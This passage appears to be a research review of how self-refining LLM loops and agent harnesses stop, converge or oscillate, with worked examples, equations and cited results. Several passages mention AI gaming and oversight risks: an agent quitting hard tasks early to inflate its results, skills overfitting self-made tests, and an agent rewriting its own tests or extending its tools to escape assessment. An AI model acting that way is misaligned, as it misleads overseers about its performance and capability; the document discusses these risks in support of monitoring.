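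The similarity rule used 38% fewer tokens at about the same quality, although the scores are too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. Adding the quality check made the loop stop sooner, but the judge's calls brought the total to 2.3 times the tokens of running all six rounds.

The 38% saving is weaker evidence for measuring similarity than it appears, because always running three rounds saved more at the same quality, and returning the first draft did better still. The answers were short, and Shrivastava notes that a long document might leave more for revision to improve.

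The rule can also miss changes that matter. When the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the third and fourth drafts were only 0.007 apart, although the answer had grown from 110 words to 162. Changing "yes" to "no" can reverse an answer, and one wrong character can break a script, with little change in the embedding. The rule also never ends a loop that alternates between two very different versions, because each draft is far from the one before it. Comparing each version with all the earlier ones would detect the repetition.

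### Which version to return

In Shrivastava's test, picking the best-scoring round for each question raised quality by 0.115, much more than any change to the stopping rule did. Shrivastava concludes that deciding when to stop is easy and that finding the best round is the open problem. A loop only has to detect that little is changing in order to stop, but it needs a good judge to rank its versions and pick the best one. The judge in this test had access to the correct answers, so a loop in real use couldn't pick rounds this way.

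The 0.115 probably overestimates the gain from a perfect choice, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If six drafts were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still be about 0.11 above the average.

Even so, a loop with a reasonably good score can easily improve on returning its last version by saving every version and returning the one that scored highest, which is how patience 3 got 0.66 in the example. The kernel repair agent also uses its saved version during the run. After each validation, the software keeps the highest-scoring kernel, and if two attempts in a row fail to beat it, the next repair starts from that kernel. This limit on failed attempts works like patience, except that reaching it sends the loop back to the best version instead of stopping it.

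OpenSkill edits one set of skill files in place and deploys the final version. On a social-reasoning benchmark, its average reward was 82.7% with a limit of three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the skills got better at OpenSkill's self-made tests and worse at the real task. Deploying the last version instead of an earlier one may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. If the self-made tests were the problem, keeping the version that scored best on them might not have helped much.

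### Repeated actions

An agent can also get stuck within a single attempt, making the same tool call over and over. *DeLoop* (2026) defines this as repeating an earlier call with identical arguments and getting the same result. A repeated call that returns something new does not count, because it may be useful, as when an agent checks whether a long job has finished. In the paper's example, an agent counting clusters of online servers searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found as visited, so it gets the same coordinates each time.

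Ordinary software can detect such repeats from the log. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) does this with fixed rules and no model calls. It also checks for an agent that keeps rereading the same material without editing anything.

OpenDev, a terminal coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), detects loops by checking for repeated tool calls, regardless of their results. It reduces each call to a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, and checks whether any fingerprint appears three times in the last 20 calls. If one does, OpenDev adds a warning to the conversation and skips that turn's calls. If the model then makes the same call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui includes the pause because the model may continue despite the warning.

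An agent that runs the same test command after each of three edits would also set off this detector. A user can allow the call, but nobody is there to allow it in an unattended loop. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of defects in how coding agents work, avoids such false alarms by exempting test reruns, commands whose output changes over time and deliberate batch jobs.

OpenDev's window of 20 calls catches an agent that alternates between two calls. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive repeats, so it would miss that pattern. It reminds the model after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

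Prompting an agent to stop and summarise is often enough to keep it from repeating itself. In *RADAgent* (2026), where an agent runs a DNA-sequencing pipeline, this prompt ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached the limit on calls.

A self-refinement loop can check each new version of its artifact against an archive of earlier ones. An exact match shows that the loop has returned to an earlier version. The loop may still not repeat the edits that followed, because a model can propose a different edit when it sees the same text again.

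### When the model decides

A loop can also let the model decide when to stop. One of Shrivastava's rules ended the loop when the critic approved a draft. With that rule alone, the loop still averaged the full six rounds.

Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) found the opposite problem in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*. In their system, a model tries to speed up programs by rearranging the loops in their code, for example by splitting repeated steps across several processors. A compiler checks whether each proposal would preserve the program's results, then runs the valid ones and reports their speed. The model can issue a stop command when it has no more ideas.

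The model often tried to stop too early, sometimes just after a large gain, apparently to avoid losing it, and sometimes after several failures in a row. The software could then tell it to keep exploring. Across 150 benchmark programs, with 40 runs each, runs that used all 30 proposals made the programs 2.66 times as fast on average. Runs that let the model stop early matched that speedup only if the software kept the model going past its fifth attempt to quit.

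Nearly two-thirds of all proposals were unusable, so several failures in a row were poor evidence that no improvements remained. The average speedup rose from 1.41 after one proposal to 2.15 after ten and 3.06 after 75. Returns diminished, but the runs had no obvious stopping point. The right place to stop depends on how much the extra speed is worth. These results come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is well behind current models, and newer models may be better at judging when to stop.

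When the model signals that it is finished, OpenDev checks for unfinished items on the agent's task list and unread messages from the user before letting the loop stop. If it finds any, the agent has to continue. This catches missed steps, but not steps that the agent wrongly marked as done.

### Hard limits

Every rule above except the fixed cap can fail to end a loop, so a loop also needs limits on rounds, tokens, time or money that apply regardless of the scores or the model's output. Shrivastava's proof that the writer-and-critic loop always terminates relies entirely on the cap. The counter goes up by one each round, and no setting can switch the cap off.

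A cap on rounds does not necessarily limit how many tokens a loop uses. In the program-speeding experiment, the limit of 30 counted only new proposals, so replies in which the model repeated itself or tried to quit used tokens without counting toward the limit. In 2% of cases the model kept trying to quit, and the dialogue ended only when it reached a separate length limit. Later rounds also use more tokens than earlier ones, because each message to the model includes the whole conversation so far.

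The kernel repair agent has nested limits. It gets at most 240 turns per session and 600 per task. It can make five repair attempts, at most three of them for build errors. Total time is also limited. Software outside the agent keeps the counts in a log that survives crashes. Sun and colleagues don't let the agent control these limits, because an agent that could end its own tasks might quit the hard ones early and make its overall results look better.

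Within those limits, the system originally had a second layer of rules for judging whether the work was progressing. Six of them checked for signs such as oscillation, repeated edits in the same direction, or an accuracy ceiling set by 16-bit arithmetic. The system also gave each task only 480 turns at first, and allowed the rest if the task produced a new best kernel or passed 90% of the full tests.

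Sun and colleagues tested the system without this layer of rules. It repaired 18 of the 27 kernels either way, but removing the rules cut average token use per kernel from 19.0 million to 13.6 million. Each version ran only once per kernel, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rules saved tokens. Both versions kept the hard limits and restored the best kernel, so the comparison doesn't measure how much those features help.

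OpenSkill combines a check with several limits. If the skills fail the self-made tests, the agent gets at most three retries. The loop also ends after three idle steps or ten stale ones. The software gives a warning at 70% of the token budget and stops the run at 90%. The warning presumably gives the agent time to finish what it is writing, which matters because OpenSkill deploys the files in whatever state they are in when the loop ends.

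### Naming the end state

When several rules can end a loop, the log should record which one did. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends that every loop end in a named state, such as success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error or an empty budget must never count as success. Macedo read 50 loop designs in one public catalogue and found that 74% named their end states. These designs are written instructions, so the figure does not show how reliably agents follow them.

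Four states cover most cases:

| End state | What happened | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The artifact passed the required check | Test it on held-out tasks, then use it |
| Stalled | The scores or versions stopped changing, or the agent kept repeating itself | Change the approach, the model or the judge before running more rounds |
| Out of budget | A hard limit ended the run | Resume from the best version if another round is worth the cost |
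| Failed | A tool, test or model call broke | Repair it and rerun, since the scores may be meaningless |

Suppose the developer in the eight-round example needed a score of 0.65 and set a cap of 8 rounds. The loop stops at the cap and returns its last version, which scored 0.63. If the log records only "completed", a person or another program may use that prompt as though it had met the target. If the log recorded "out of budget" instead, someone would have a reason to check the archive, where the version from round 5 did meet the target.

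Separating "failed" from "stalled" would also have helped with the five OpenSkill tasks where the testing process broke down. A score of zero on these tasks looked like bad work, but the tests needed repair. A "solved" label should name the check that was passed, because passing tests the agent made itself is much weaker evidence than passing the hidden tests.

The log also has to record the actual reason a run ended. An earlier version of Shrivastava's software determined the reason after the run was over and checked the rules in a different order from the live loop, so it could record the wrong rule. Shrivastava fixed this by having the same code end the run and supply the reason.

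## Do these loops converge, and to what?

A loop's text or score can stop changing while the answer is still wrong. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared repeated self-correction on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The multiple-choice answers hardly changed from round to round, and models rarely overturned an answer that was wrong at the start. A loop that stops when its answer stops changing would have returned those wrong answers.

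The score can also settle while the text keeps changing. If each round breaks as many answers as it fixes, accuracy stays level even though the model now gets different questions right. Revision may also move the text towards what the revising model would have written anyway. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision had this effect. It mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently.

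### Why the gains have to shrink

Suppose $V$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, $z_t$ is the artifact after $t$ rounds, and $\eta_t$ is the gain in round $t$. The final score is the starting score plus all the gains, and it can't exceed 1, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0).$$

If the maximum score is 1, a prompt that starts at 0.60 can gain at most 0.40, however long the loop runs. If the loop never keeps a worse version, at most eight rounds can each gain 0.05 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proves a version of this for expected gains, with any fixed ceiling in place of 1.

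The proof doesn't limit when the gains arrive, so a loop could gain nothing for ten rounds and 0.30 in the eleventh. The loop may also settle well below the ceiling. If the prompt starts at 0.60 and the gains halve each round (0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on), they add up to 0.20 and the score approaches 0.80.

The proof also works only for scores that have a maximum. A pass rate has one, but the number of transactions a program handles per second has no obvious limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect loops to level off on scores like that too, but they can't prove it.

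### When right answers can break

A loop with no acceptance rule can lose ground as well as gain it. Suppose a model reconsiders its answers to a set of questions every round, and let $a(t)$ be the share that are right after $t$ rounds. In each round, a right answer stays right with chance $k$, and the model repairs a wrong one with chance $r$. The right answers in the next round are the ones that survived plus the ones it repaired:

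$$a(t+1) = k\,a(t) + r\,(1 - a(t)) = r + (k - r)\,a(t).$$

Accuracy settles at the value $a^*$ that another round would leave unchanged. Setting $a^* = r + (k-r)a^*$ gives

$$a^* = \frac{r}{1 - k + r}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that each round multiplies the distance from $a^*$ by $k - r$, so

$$a(t) = a^* + (k-r)^t\,(a(0) - a^*).$$

With $k = 0.95$ and $r = 0.10$, accuracy settles at $0.10/0.15$, or about 0.667. The same model with the same prompt therefore raises accuracy if it starts below that level and lowers it if it starts above.

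| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.593 | 0.634 | 0.660 |
| Starting at 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.726 | 0.693 | 0.672 |

On 1,000 questions, this loop settles at about 667 right answers. Each further round breaks about 33 of those (5%) and repairs about 33 of the 333 wrong ones (10%), so the score stays about the same while individual answers keep changing.

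The accuracy a loop settles at depends heavily on how often it breaks right answers. To settle at 95%, a model that breaks 5% of its right answers each round has to repair 95% of its wrong ones. If it breaks only 0.5%, repairing 10% of the wrong ones is enough.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation and tested it on eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. They estimated the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round, predicted accuracy over the next few rounds, and compared the prediction with five actual rounds. The predicted and actual curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

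Llama3-8B's accuracy also moved to the same final value when planted right and wrong answers set its starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made the model give up more of its right answers, so its accuracy on maths problems fell towards a lower limit. When a perfect verifier, such as an answer key, protected every right answer, $k$ was 1 and accuracy rose towards 100%.

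The limit in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' theory depends on the model and the prompt, so they go too far in writing that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside information. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are also far behind current ones.

The equation also assumes that $k$ and $r$ stay constant, which can fail when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose 100 answers are wrong. The model can't repair 80 of them, and has a 50% chance per round of repairing each of the other 20. The first round repairs about 10, so $r$ is about 0.10. The second repairs about 5 of the remaining 90, so $r$ drops to about 0.056. Even if no right answer ever becomes wrong, the model can repair only 20, while a constant $r$ of 0.10 predicts that it will eventually repair all 100.

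Yang, Zhang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B. But in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, models answering open-ended questions changed right answers to wrong ones more often as revisions accumulated. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) gives each problem its own pair of rates to account for differences in difficulty.

### Four attempts at real software issues

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how quickly the gains shrink when a coding agent revises its own work. The agent had four attempts at each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. It used either Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Before each new attempt, it received nothing, its previous patch, or its previous patch and a list of the target tests that still failed. They ran each combination of issue, model and feedback five times,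 for a total of 1,650 runs.

The score was the share of tests that passed. The official software grades only a final patch, so the researchers wrote their own scorer and checked it on patches known to be correct. It wrongly failed 23 of the first 50. They fixed the faults they could, dropped tasks the scorer couldn't handle and added others, which may have made the set easier than the full benchmark.

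| | Second attempt | Third attempt | Fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: mean gain in best score so far | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet: mean gain in best score so far | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Haiku: share of unsolved runs that improved | 15% | 7% | 9% |
| Sonnet: share of unsolved runs that improved | 42% | 36% | 22% |

About 60% of the gain from revision came in the second attempt. The gains had to shrink eventually, because the best score so far can't fall and can't go above 1. So the data show how fast the loop levelled off on these tasks, but they don't test the theory.

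Part of the decline also comes from how the researchers measured it. Solved tasks stay in the average and contribute gains of zero, and the tasks still unsolved are the harder ones. The bottom two rows, which cover the runs with test feedback, avoid the first problem but not the second. Once a solution passed, the loop stopped revising it and filled in a perfect score for the remaining rounds, so the results don't show whether further revision would have broken some of those solutions.

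In the runs with test feedback, the score stayed the same in 80% to 95% of comparisons between consecutive rounds. Many of those rounds never ran because the task was already solved. Rounds that ran but left the score unchanged made up 52% to 59% of all comparisons for Haiku and 13% to 21% for Sonnet.

The score fell in at most 2.9% of comparisons. The maximum was for Sonnet's second attempt, where 8 of 275 runs scored lower. But only 113 of those runs needed a second attempt, so about 7% of second attempts lowered the score.

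Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues advise developers to put resources into the first attempt instead of a longer revision loop. That advice fits Haiku much better than Sonnet. Their figures imply that, among runs that didn't fully pass at first, about 73% of Haiku's never changed score, compared with about 25% of Sonnet's. An unchanged score doesn't show that the code stayed the same, because the agent could have replaced its patch with another that did equally well on the tests. The researchers didn't compare the patches.

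Model strength made a large difference. Across feedback types, Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of tasks and Haiku solved 44% to 49%, with a task counted as solved when at least 60% of its tests passed. The type of feedback had no detectable effect, but the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. They defined a session as a series of commits, or saved changes, made with AI less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed per commit fell over time. They estimated that each commit typically changed 77% as many lines as the one before.

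The pattern was similar in 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools, with a ratio of 0.86. People commonly make the big changes first and polish afterwards, so smaller changes late in a session don't show that the AI has run out of possible improvements. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of whether the code got better.

### Can new tools raise the ceiling?

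A loop that has levelled off may have reached the limit of its model or only the limit of its current tools. Suppose the expenses agent has no tool that can open an Excel workbook. It can't total the six folders with workbooks, no matter how the loop rewrites the prompt, so it can score at most 14 out of 20. If the loop then writes a program that converts workbooks to CSV, the same model's score can jump after many flat rounds.

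Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues base their argument on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of edits an agent can make. In their example, an agent can't judge its patches because a test fails at random, so it writes a script to isolate the test. In later rounds, it can use the script to check patches it couldn't check before. The second assumption is that each fixed model has a maximum quality that no harness it could build would exceed.

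If both assumptions hold, a loop with a fixed model must eventually level off, but it may jump between several plateaus first. Nobody has measured whether either assumption is true. The second also doesn't specify how high the ceiling is, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular plateau is the last.

The researchers also argue that adding agents doesn't raise the ceiling, because the best of several answers is no better than the best agent's. That is true for a single task, but across many tasks, two agents that solve different ones can together solve more than either alone, if something can recognise the right answers. Their own agents tended to fail on the same tasks. They tested 30 agents, which differed only in model, feedback and repeat run. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, and there was at least one task that none of them solved.

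### Where harness evolution levels off

Loops that rewrite a whole harness are a more direct test of what new tools can do. In Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, nine models each had up to 20 rounds to improve the harness of another fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting harness could only run shell commands and submit an answer. These are the scores on 448 held-out tasks for three of the nine, along with a set of harnesses that engineers built by hand:

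| | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Edited by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Edited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Edited by GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Built by engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The search score roughly quadrupled, largely because the new harnesses had tools for searching the web and reading pages. Office work, which needs specialised procedures, hardly improved. These results fit the idea that better tools extend what a fixed model can do. But most tasks got only one attempt per harness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original harness could have solved the same tasks with many more tries.

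Huang, Yang and colleagues report that models often found good designs early and then made harmful changes. Their main evidence is that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 had the highest average best-so-far scores on the selection set but finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the held-out tasks. This evidence is indirect because the two scores come from different tasks, and a best-so-far score doesn't fall when a later design is worse.

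Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 rounds. Most of the other models stopped early after proposing invalid code or getting stuck in their reasoning, so a better harness may still have been possible. When the researchers raised the budget for Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 from 10 rounds to 15 and then 20, with more time and steps, the final scores rose each time. They ran every experiment only once, so some of the differences may be luck.

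Longer runs in other studies also levelled off. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), the developers planned a search of 300 generations but ended it after 72 because they saw no further meaningful gains. Whether a loop has levelled off can also depend on the measure. On 12 tasks in the same paper, one evolved harness raised the number solved on the first try from 2 to 6, and the number solved at least once in five tries from 5 to 9. A later version solved 10 tasks at least once in five tries, but 5 on the first try.

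*StudyBench* (2026) did extended runs of five self-improvement methods on Qwen3-8B, and every one ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. Three of the methods train the model's weights and two edit only text. Total computing time ranged from 8 to 614 GPU-hours, and the highest plateau came from a text-editing method that did not use the most GPU-hours.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied which failures remained after a loop levelled off. Their loop edited a harness for travel-planning tasks. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's held-out score from 0.16 to 0.30 over 13 rounds, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 0.32 to 0.44 over five. They separated process failures, such as repeating a call or running out of steps, from content failures, where the agent delivers a poor plan.

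On the development tasks, the 4B model delivered a plan in 88% of attempts, up from 59%. But content failures rose from 10% of attempts to 28%, because many attempts that used to get stuck now ended in a poor plan. For the 9B model, content failures stayed at about 25%.

A harness that only helps the agent finish can't raise the overall score above the average score of the delivered plans. An undelivered plan scores zero, so the overall score is the delivery rate times that average. The 4B model's delivered plans averaged 0.266 at the start, so if they got no better, delivering a plan every time would raise the overall score only to 0.266.

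Tian and colleagues then trained the models' weights on successful attempts, which cut the 9B model's content failures to 5–7%. That suggests the harness loop had reached a limit that training could exceed. However, the reports given to the model proposing edits contained mainly process measures and no summary of why delivered plans lost marks. A loop with better reports might have gone further without training.

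A fixed model can also fail to use the tools it has. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), Qwen3-32B loaded the updated harness only 25% of the time, while strong models loaded it about 96% of the time. Updates written by models of very different strength produced similar gains, but mid-tier models benefited most from using them.

### The experiment nobody has run

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether new tools extend what a fixed model can achieve. It would compare four harnesses. The first has no tools, the second lets the agent run tests, and the third also lets it search the code. The fourth lets the agent write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. All four would get the same tasks and run every round, even after a task had passed, which would remove both problems with the earlier measurements.

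The researchers have not run this experiment, but they would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If better tools raise that share, the agent can solve tasks it couldn't solve before, rather than just solving the same ones sooner. If the share stays flat across all four harnesses, their hypothesis is wrong for these tools.

They argue that the answer matters for oversight. AI developers' safety frameworks call for testing models with strong harnesses, but mostly tie new assessments to training events, such as the end of a training run or a large increase in computing power. An agent that can extend its abilities by writing tools could become more capable without triggering a new assessment.

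The researchers therefore recommend monitoring whether a system expands its own tools, tests or ways of dividing up tasks, as well as whether its weights change. This would produce some false alarms, because a new tool may add little. Changes to the tests need particular attention, because an agent that can rewrite its tests can raise its score by making them easier.

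## Why do loops oscillate on rugged objectives?

Some loops level off because they keep undoing their own edits. They oscillate between versions or scores without making lasting progress. This can happen when instructions affect one another, so that an edit that helps one prompt harms another.

### Two rules that conflict

Suppose an agent answers questions about company reports, and a checker marks its answers on 20 tasks. Eight tasks are easy and pass under any prompt. Five require a citation for every claim, five require an answer under 100 words, and two are too hard for the agent. The loop can add or remove three lines in the agent's prompt: a citation rule, a brevity rule, and a priority clause requiring the agent to cut details before citations.

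| Lines in the prompt | Easy tasks (8) | Citation tasks (5) | Short-answer tasks (5) | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Citation rule | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Brevity rule | 8 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Both rules | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Both rules and the priority clause | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

When an agent is given a word limit and a rule requiring citations, but isn't told which takes priority, it sometimes drops citations to save words and sometimes exceeds the limit to include them.

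A loop that has no acceptance rule and only responds to the latest failures can swap the two rules forever. If it starts with the citation rule, most failures are answers that are too long. The loop diagnoses the citations as the cause and replaces that rule with the brevity rule. In the next round, most failures are answers without citations, so the loop swaps the rules back. The score is 13 every time, although ten of the 20 results change in each round.

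Greedy acceptance ends the swapping, but the score stays at 13. Swapping the rules only ties the current score, and adding the second rule lowers it to 11. Adding the priority clause alone changes nothing, because the prompt has no second rule for it to rank. The citation prompt is therefore a local peak, a version that no small edit improves. To reach 16 without first accepting a tie or a loss, the loop has to add the second rule and the priority clause together or restart from a different prompt, such as the version with both rules, where adding the priority clause raises the score from 11 to 16.

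### What makes an objective rugged

A rugged objective is a score with many local peaks, on which small edits can cause large changes. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model is a standard way to study this, because two numbers control how rugged it is. Fontanari (2015), in *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning*, describes each version as a string of $N$ parts that are either 0 or 1. The score is the average of $N$ contributions:

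$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_{i+K}).$$

The contribution of part $i$ depends on its own setting and the settings of the next $K$ parts, wrapping round at the end of the string. Each combination of these settings has a random value between 0 and 1. In a prompt, a part could be a line that is present or absent, and $K$ would be the number of other lines that affect how well that line works.

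When $K = 0$, each part has one setting that is better regardless of how the other parts are set, so a loop that tests one part at a time reaches the only peak. When $K = N-1$, changing any part randomly redraws every part's contribution to the score, so neighbouring versions have unrelated scores. A version then has a 1 in $N+1$ chance of being a peak, meaning that it beats all $N$ of its neighbours. With 12 parts, there are about 315 peaks on average among 4,096 versions.

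One of Fontanari's landscapes, with $N = 12$ and $K = 2$, had five peaks. The four lower ones reached 77%, 91%, 92% and 98% of the highest score. Being stuck matters at 77% but hardly at 98%, and testing only single changes doesn't reveal which peak a loop has reached.

An objective is rugged only if changes interact, as *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) explains for genetic mutations. If the citation and brevity rules affected the score independently, the prompt with both would score 18, and the loop could not raise the score by dropping either.

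Autocorrelation measures how well one version's score predicts the scores of its neighbours. If $v$ and $v'$ are versions one edit apart, $S$ is the score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, then

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(S(v)-\mu)(S(v')-\mu)\big]}{\sigma^2}.$$

Neighbouring versions have nearly the same score when $r$ is near 1, while an $r$ of 0 means one version's score doesn't help predict the next. In the NK model, changing one part redraws $K+1$ of the $N$ contributions and leaves the rest unchanged, so $r$ is $1 - (K+1)/N$ on average.

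| NK model with $N = 12$ | Expected autocorrelation | Number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| $K = 0$ | 0.92 | 1 |
| $K = 2$ | 0.75 | 5 in Fontanari's landscape |
| $K = 11$ | 0 | About 315 on average |

*Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a paper on finding good software settings, counts an autocorrelation of 0.5 or more as fairly smooth and 0.2 or less as highly rugged. The expected autocorrelation for $K = 2$ is well inside the smooth range, yet Fontanari's landscape has four peaks where a loop could get stuck. The autocorrelation across the eight combinations of lines in the company-reports example is only 0.05.

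### When a loop cannot cycle

A loop can't return to an earlier incumbent if it accepts only strict improvements in a fixed score with no noise. Each incumbent scores higher than the one before, so returning to version $v$ would require $S(v) > S(v)$, which is impossible. If the score is the number of tasks passed out of 20 and starts at 13, the loop can accept at most seven edits. It can still propose the same rejected edit many times.

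That guarantee disappears if the loop accepts ties, because it can then swap the citation and brevity rules forever at 13. But accepting ties can also help: the loop could add the priority clause to the citation prompt for no gain, then add the brevity rule and reach 16. A loop that accepts ties but never returns to earlier versions can still take this route without cycling.

Noise also removes the guarantee if the loop rescores both versions every round. Suppose the two 13-point prompts each score 12, 13 or 14 with equal probability. The candidate beats the incumbent in three of the nine possible pairs of scores, so the loop swaps them about once every three rounds and records an improvement each time. If the loop stores the incumbent's first score instead, the recorded score can only rise, but a luckily high score can make the loop reject better versions.

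The same thing can happen when the tasks change. To save money, a developer might have the loop score each round on a new batch of five tasks. On a batch with one easy task, three citation tasks and one short-answer task, the citation prompt wins 4 to 2. If the next batch has three short-answer tasks and one citation task, the brevity prompt wins by the same margin. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses about 20,000 results and links failures of prompt optimisation to interactions between edits and the particular benchmark. Batches that differ enough could presumably cause the same problem within one loop.

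A model judge's preferences can also shift, for example if its prompt includes the latest user complaints. It may give more weight to the brevity rule after complaints about long answers, and to the citation rule after complaints about missing sources. Even a judge with stable preferences can cause a cycle if it only compares versions in pairs. It might prefer version B to A, C to B and A to C, so the loop returns to A after three changes, each accepted as an improvement.

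### How rugged are real prompts?

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues measured the ruggedness of three benchmarks. In Formula, a model turns descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions; in FiNER, it classifies terms in financial text; and in AppWorld, it works with simulated phone apps. They collected every prompt that had ranked in the top two during their optimisation runs, which gave 85 prompts for Formula, 96 for FiNER and 58 for AppWorld. They then turned each prompt into an embedding and checked how differences in accuracy between prompts grew with the distance between their embeddings.

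They didn't compute autocorrelation directly, because the prompts formed clusters with different average accuracies, which produced misleading negative values. They used a semivariogram instead, a tool from geostatistics:

$$\gamma(d) = \frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(s_i - s_j)^2,$$

where $P_d$ is the set of prompt pairs about $d$ apart and $s_i$ is the training accuracy of prompt $i$. When similar prompts have similar accuracy, $\gamma$ is low at short distances and rises until distance no longer matters. A curve fitted to these points gives a range $\ell$, and an implied correlation of $e^{-d/\ell}$.

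| | Range $\ell$ | Implied correlation at distance 0.1 | Implied correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Formula and AppWorld are rugged by this measure, while FiNER stays correlated over about four times the distance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that on FiNER, a rule that helps the model tell one family of terms apart also helps with other families.

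The sample includes only prompts that did well enough to reach the top two. A prompt like the 11-point one with both rules might never have entered it, so the real landscapes could have deeper valleys than the measurements suggest. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changes to formatting alone, which may barely change an embedding, caused large differences in accuracy.

They also compared three ways of proposing edits: random variations guided by a summary of errors, a genetic algorithm that combines prompts, and SAGE, whose agents write code to analyse the errors. SAGE did best on Formula, with 86.5% against 85.5% for the other two. The genetic algorithm did best on AppWorld, with 79.8% against SAGE's 79.2%, and random variation did best on FiNER, with 77.5% against 76.5%.

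Zhu and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone doesn't predict the best optimiser, because Formula and AppWorld are equally rugged but had different winners. They think the type of error matters more, and that deep analysis helps most when one reasoning mistake leads to others. But the margins are too small to support much of a conclusion either way. SAGE's lead on Formula is about two tasks out of 200, and the genetic algorithm's lead on AppWorld is about one out of 168.

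### Why criticism is not a gradient

The "gradients" in ProTeGi are written criticisms of a prompt. With a real gradient, a small enough step in the right direction improves a smooth score. Zhu and colleagues argue that criticism lacks this property and that prompt optimisation is a search by trial and error. They cite *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which they say attributes the gains to exploration and to selecting prompts on a validation set.

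Melcer and colleagues tested the gradient analogy by giving the optimiser wrong answers, which should push the prompt in the wrong direction if criticism works like a gradient. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found no significant loss of accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic. The optimiser also didn't fit the prompts to the wrong answers over 100 steps on the same 30 examples. They suggest this is probably because the edits mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely use anything specific to one question.

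Each configuration without validation had 30 runs, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. The configurations with validation had only five runs each, so the lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence that no difference exists.

Melcer and colleagues are also more cautious about selection than Zhu and colleagues' summary suggests. Their main comparisons showed no significant benefit from choosing prompts on a validation set. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, choosing the best of five candidates helped, but testing a single candidate against the current prompt had no significant effect. On that task, the benefit seemed to come from having more chances to find a good prompt, and there was little sign that rejecting bad ones helped.

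Melcer and colleagues point out that the analogy also has no clear equivalent of step size. A numerical optimiser that keeps overshooting can take smaller steps, but a prompt-editing loop can still change ten results out of 20 by editing a single line, even if it changes fewer words.

### Where researchers have seen cycling

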